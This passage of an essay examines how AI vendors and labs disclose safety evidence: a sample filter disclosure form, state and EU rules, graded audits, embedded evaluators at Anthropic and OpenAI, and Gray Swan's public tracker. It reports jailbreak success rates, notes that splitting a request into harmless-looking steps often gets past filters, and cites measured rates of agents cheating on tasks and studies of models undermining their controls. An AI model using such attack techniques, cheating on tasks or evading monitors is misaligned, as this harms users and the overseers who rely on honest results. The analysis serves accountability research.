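| Product and version | Filter 3.2 on default settings, through the developer interface, May 4–15 |
| Threat | Typed requests in English for help with violent crime |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, instructions hidden in documents |
| Plain requests | 5 of 9,000 got through (0.06%, upper bound 0.12%) |
| Jailbreaks already in circulation | 30 of 900 got through (3.3%, upper bound 4.5%) |
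| New attacks written to beat this filter | 65 of 100 got through (65%, upper bound 73%) |
| Attackers' effort | Three testers, up to 40 hours each; all three got through, the fastest in 50 minutes and the slowest in six hours |
| False alarms | 140 of 10,000 ordinary requests |
| Who tested and who paid | An outside firm chose the attacks; the vendor paid and had promised in advance to publish the result |
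| Known failures | Splitting a request into harmless-looking steps often works |
| Changes since the test | Version 3.3 came out on June 20, with no retest so far |

Two buyers should reach different conclusions from this form. A school that mainly worries about pupils typing rude or violent requests can be more than 99% confident that the filter will stop a plainly worded English one. A bank that expects skilled attackers should assume those attackers will get through. The original claim would have made the bank badly overconfident, though it was about right for the school.

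The row on effort matters because a block rate against new attacks depends on how long the testers try. If the testers had stopped after 30 minutes, none would have succeeded. The row on false alarms matters because a vendor can improve every other number by making the filter block more of everything.

The bounds have the same limits as the Claude Code bound. A vendor could also fill in the form dishonestly, or choose three friendly testers who give up early. Fixed fields would make gaps more obvious than the open-ended questions in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets, but someone would still have to check that the entries are true.

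A vendor could say in one sentence of advertising that its filter "stops nearly all plain requests in English, but three hired attackers each got past it within a day". A rule would have to require that sentence, because no marketing department would choose it.

### What laws and proposals ask for

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the most powerful models. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

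The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to send regulators a detailed report on each of their most powerful models.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims, and state how much assurance each audit provides.

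| Arrangement | What companies provide | Who checks | What they may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports to the state | The attorney general can sue, but nobody has to verify each report | Trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety; companies must describe and justify what they redact, as far as those concerns allow |
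| RAISE Act | Much the same | A new office within the state's financial regulator | Much the same |
| EU code | Framework and model reports to regulators, technical documentation to firms that build on the model | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases | Nearly everything except summaries, which companies publish only where needed to deal with the risk |
| Frontier AI auditing | Access to models, records and staff | Independent auditors | Sensitive details; boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report |

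None of the three legal arrangements requires a company to publish anything like the form above. A developer can comply with SB 53 without saying how many attacks got past its filter or how hard the testers tried. Each company also writes its own framework, so buyers can't easily compare them.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how a company manages them, and whether it follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about a filter for biological weapons could break this law, but a false claim about a filter that protects customers' bank details probably wouldn't. Ordinary consumer protection law still applies to the second claim.

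The EU code gives regulators much better information than it gives buyers. That information can still protect buyers if regulators make companies fix weak safeguards, just as people can eat safely in restaurants without reading inspectors' notes. But the code does little to help a buyer choose between two legal products.

### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more can't produce well-calibrated trust by itself, because many details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for developers of advanced AI in general. At Level 2, their proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, auditors could rule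 out serious deception by the company.

A graded audit could fix the main problem with ordinary certificates, which is that buyers don't know how many weak vendors pass. In the invented example from the opening section, 80% of weak vendors passed, so the certificate raised a buyer's confidence only from 50% to 54%. A deeper audit that passed 20% of them would raise it to 83%. But the audit levels describe how an audit is done, and nobody has measured how often a weak vendor would pass at each level.

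Buyers could easily misread the levels as grades for safety. A company could go through a Level 2 audit, get a damning report and truthfully advertise that it was "audited to Level 2". The level should never appear without the auditor's conclusion.

The proposal improves on a SOC 2 report in other ways. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if an assumption stopped being true, for instance because the company had changed its model. Auditors would also disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. That is sensible, given how much audits in Gujarat improved after researchers changed who paid and who checked.

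Several of the contributors work for organizations that would carry out or insure such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in more audits being done.

### METR inside Anthropic

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their workspace and equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions.

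Three weeks later, METR published two reports, which drew on confidential material, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup isn't a safeguard, but the reports show what access to confidential material can add. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that document in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's best estimate there was just under two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

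Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But readers got the estimate without the doubt, so they had reason to be too sure of it, an error Moore and Healy call overprecision. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that the figure was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

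Outsiders can't check most of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to report that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR, but unlike Anthropic, METR isn't selling them a model.

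### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
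| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | Works within agreed access and resources |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

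Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Researchers outside the program agree. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved in advance.

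EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that limits on access may leave Apollo Research unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and OpenAI's choice of partners but doesn't think the program keeps Altman's promise. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

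The publication rules are better than they first appear. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". Transluce, which isn't taking payment, will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

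These rights make a hidden gap visible, which unraveling requires. Readers still have to take the gap seriously, and the players in the number game often didn't. An assessor that couldn't answer its main question should therefore say so in the first line of its report. If the first line is "we found no evidence of sabotage" and the report doesn't mention the missing access until page 40, many readers will be more confident than they should be.

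OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but it needs a firm deadline. Otherwise, a company could hold back a bad result until the tested model is out of date.

Most of this work won't help a business decide whether to buy a chatbot, because it concerns training and internal use. There are good reasons for that focus. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Embedded assessors may do a lot to correct what regulators and the public believe about AI companies, but buyers also need tests of the finished product.

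### One set of tests for many models

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that comes closer to what buyers need. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new models and promises to publish every result, so a developer can't pick out its best score. It also keeps the test questions private so they don't end up in training data. The figures below are for three models released in November.

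| Model | Chemical weapons: attacks that succeeded | Biological weapons: attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the agent cheated on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A buyer who saw only that Astra lets through 1.4% of attacks could not tell whether that was good. The table shows that this is about a quarter of Neon's rate on the same test. This is the kind of side-by-side comparison that helped people discount biased advice, and a vendor can't easily provide it in its own report.

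The weapons figures are rates for a single attempt, so they understate what a persistent attacker could do. In Gray Swan's public attack competitions, 4,508 people attacked 26 models, and 1,179 of them (26%) succeeded at least once, although only 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts worked. The successful attackers averaged about 133 successes each, so a buyer who relies on the rate per attempt would greatly underestimate the risk from a few skilled people.

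The cheating scores are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model that cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the others would score 8%, the same as Neon. A buyer should therefore check which scenarios a model failed, because they may be unrelated to the buyer's own work.

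The tracker mostly tests models, and a product built on one of them may have stronger or weaker safeguards. Gray Swan also has some stake in the results, because it sells AI security and the models tested include a version of an Nvidia model that carries Gray Swan's Cygnet name. It publishes its methods and an independence policy, which makes it easier to check for bias, but adding a second tracker from an organization with nothing to sell would give better evidence than either tracker alone.

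### Would disclosure help attackers?

Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work, partly because the details could help attackers. That risk is real, but it is much greater for some fields of the form than for others. An attacker learns little from the number of trials, the upper bound or who paid. Gray Swan publishes success rates for attacks involving chemical weapons without publishing the attacks.

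The difficult field is "known failures", because telling buyers that a filter often misses requests in Nepali also tells attackers to use Nepali. Skilled attackers would probably find the gap quickly on their own, but careless ones might not. As a compromise, the vendor could tell existing customers about a new weakness confidentially, and tell the public once it has fixed the weakness or a deadline has passed. Security researchers have long handled software flaws similarly, often with a 90-day deadline. The secret would sometimes leak, but customers who know about the weakness can add human review or turn off a feature in the meantime.

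Keeping a filter's workings secret may protect it, but a vendor can also overuse this argument to withhold how often the filter fails, which mostly protects sales.

### The penalty for candor

Suppose two vendors sell the same filter. One publishes the full form, which shows that 65 of 100 new attacks got through. The other advertises that it blocks 99% of attacks. A buyer who takes both claims at face value will choose the second vendor, so the first has a reason to disclose less next time.

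Something similar may have happened to Anthropic. It gave METR enough access to reach an awkward conclusion, and NPR reports that METR's findings raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that improves itself. Some people responded by calling for new regulation. A rival that had given no outsiders access would have avoided that coverage.

Buyers can remove much of this penalty themselves by filling in a missing number with the typical result for similar products. Based on the results of Nasr and colleagues, a buyer might assume that 90% of new attacks get past the filter of the vendor that published no figure. The buyer should then prefer the vendor that disclosed 65%. A vendor that discloses its figure therefore wins the sale as long as its filter is better than average.

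Comparisons like Gray Swan's are useful because few buyers know what is typical. They also test candid and secretive vendors in the same way. A rule could go further and make the form a condition of sale. A vendor doesn't lose sales by being honest if its competitors have to answer the same questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy advanced AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense.

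This wouldn't remove the penalty in court, where a published failure can become evidence. A limited safe harbor could reduce it.

### Who will read it?

Most people won't read an 11-row form, and some of those who do won't know what a good result is. A disclosure can still work if specialists read it for everyone else, as insurers, journalists and consultants do. The vendor may also improve its product to avoid publishing an embarrassing number.

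Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known example of a disclosure that anyone can read. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade in the window in 1998. Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and that fewer people went to the hospital with food poisoning. But in 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reexamined the hospital figures with better data and found that the benefit to health didn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak in the region before the grades came in had made the later years look better by comparison.

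So a simple grade can change what customers do and what inspectors write without clearly making anyone safer. For AI safeguards, a single letter grade would also hide how differently a safeguard performs against casual users and skilled attackers. A better compromise might be two numbers, one for plain requests and one for attackers who adapt, with the full form available to anyone who wants it.

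### Do any of these rules change what buyers believe?

Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind these rules, but apparently not the rules themselves. The number game and the coin-jar experiments didn't involve AI or professional buyers. Erlei and colleagues used a simulated market, and Scharowski and colleagues measured how much people trusted a labeled system, but not whether that trust was justified.

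No study seems to have tested whether SB 53 or the EU code has made buyers better calibrated, and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect. Nobody appears to have tested how buyers interpret assurance levels, a redacted report by an embedded assessor, or Gray Swan's scores. The Gujarat trial measured auditors' reports and factories' pollution, but not what readers of the audits believed.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit professional software buyers and show them several real filters that have already been independently tested against skilled attackers. One group would see only the vendor's headline claim, a second would also see a certificate, a third would see the full form, and a fourth would see the form's two main numbers next to an independent result. Everyone would estimate how many of 100 attacks by skilled attackers each filter would stop. If estimates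 typically varied by about 25 points, around 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference between groups.

The test would have to include some very good filters. A form that lists many failures might make buyers more pessimistic about every product, which would look like a success if all the filters were weak. The form would pass only if it also raised people's estimates for the filters that deserved it.
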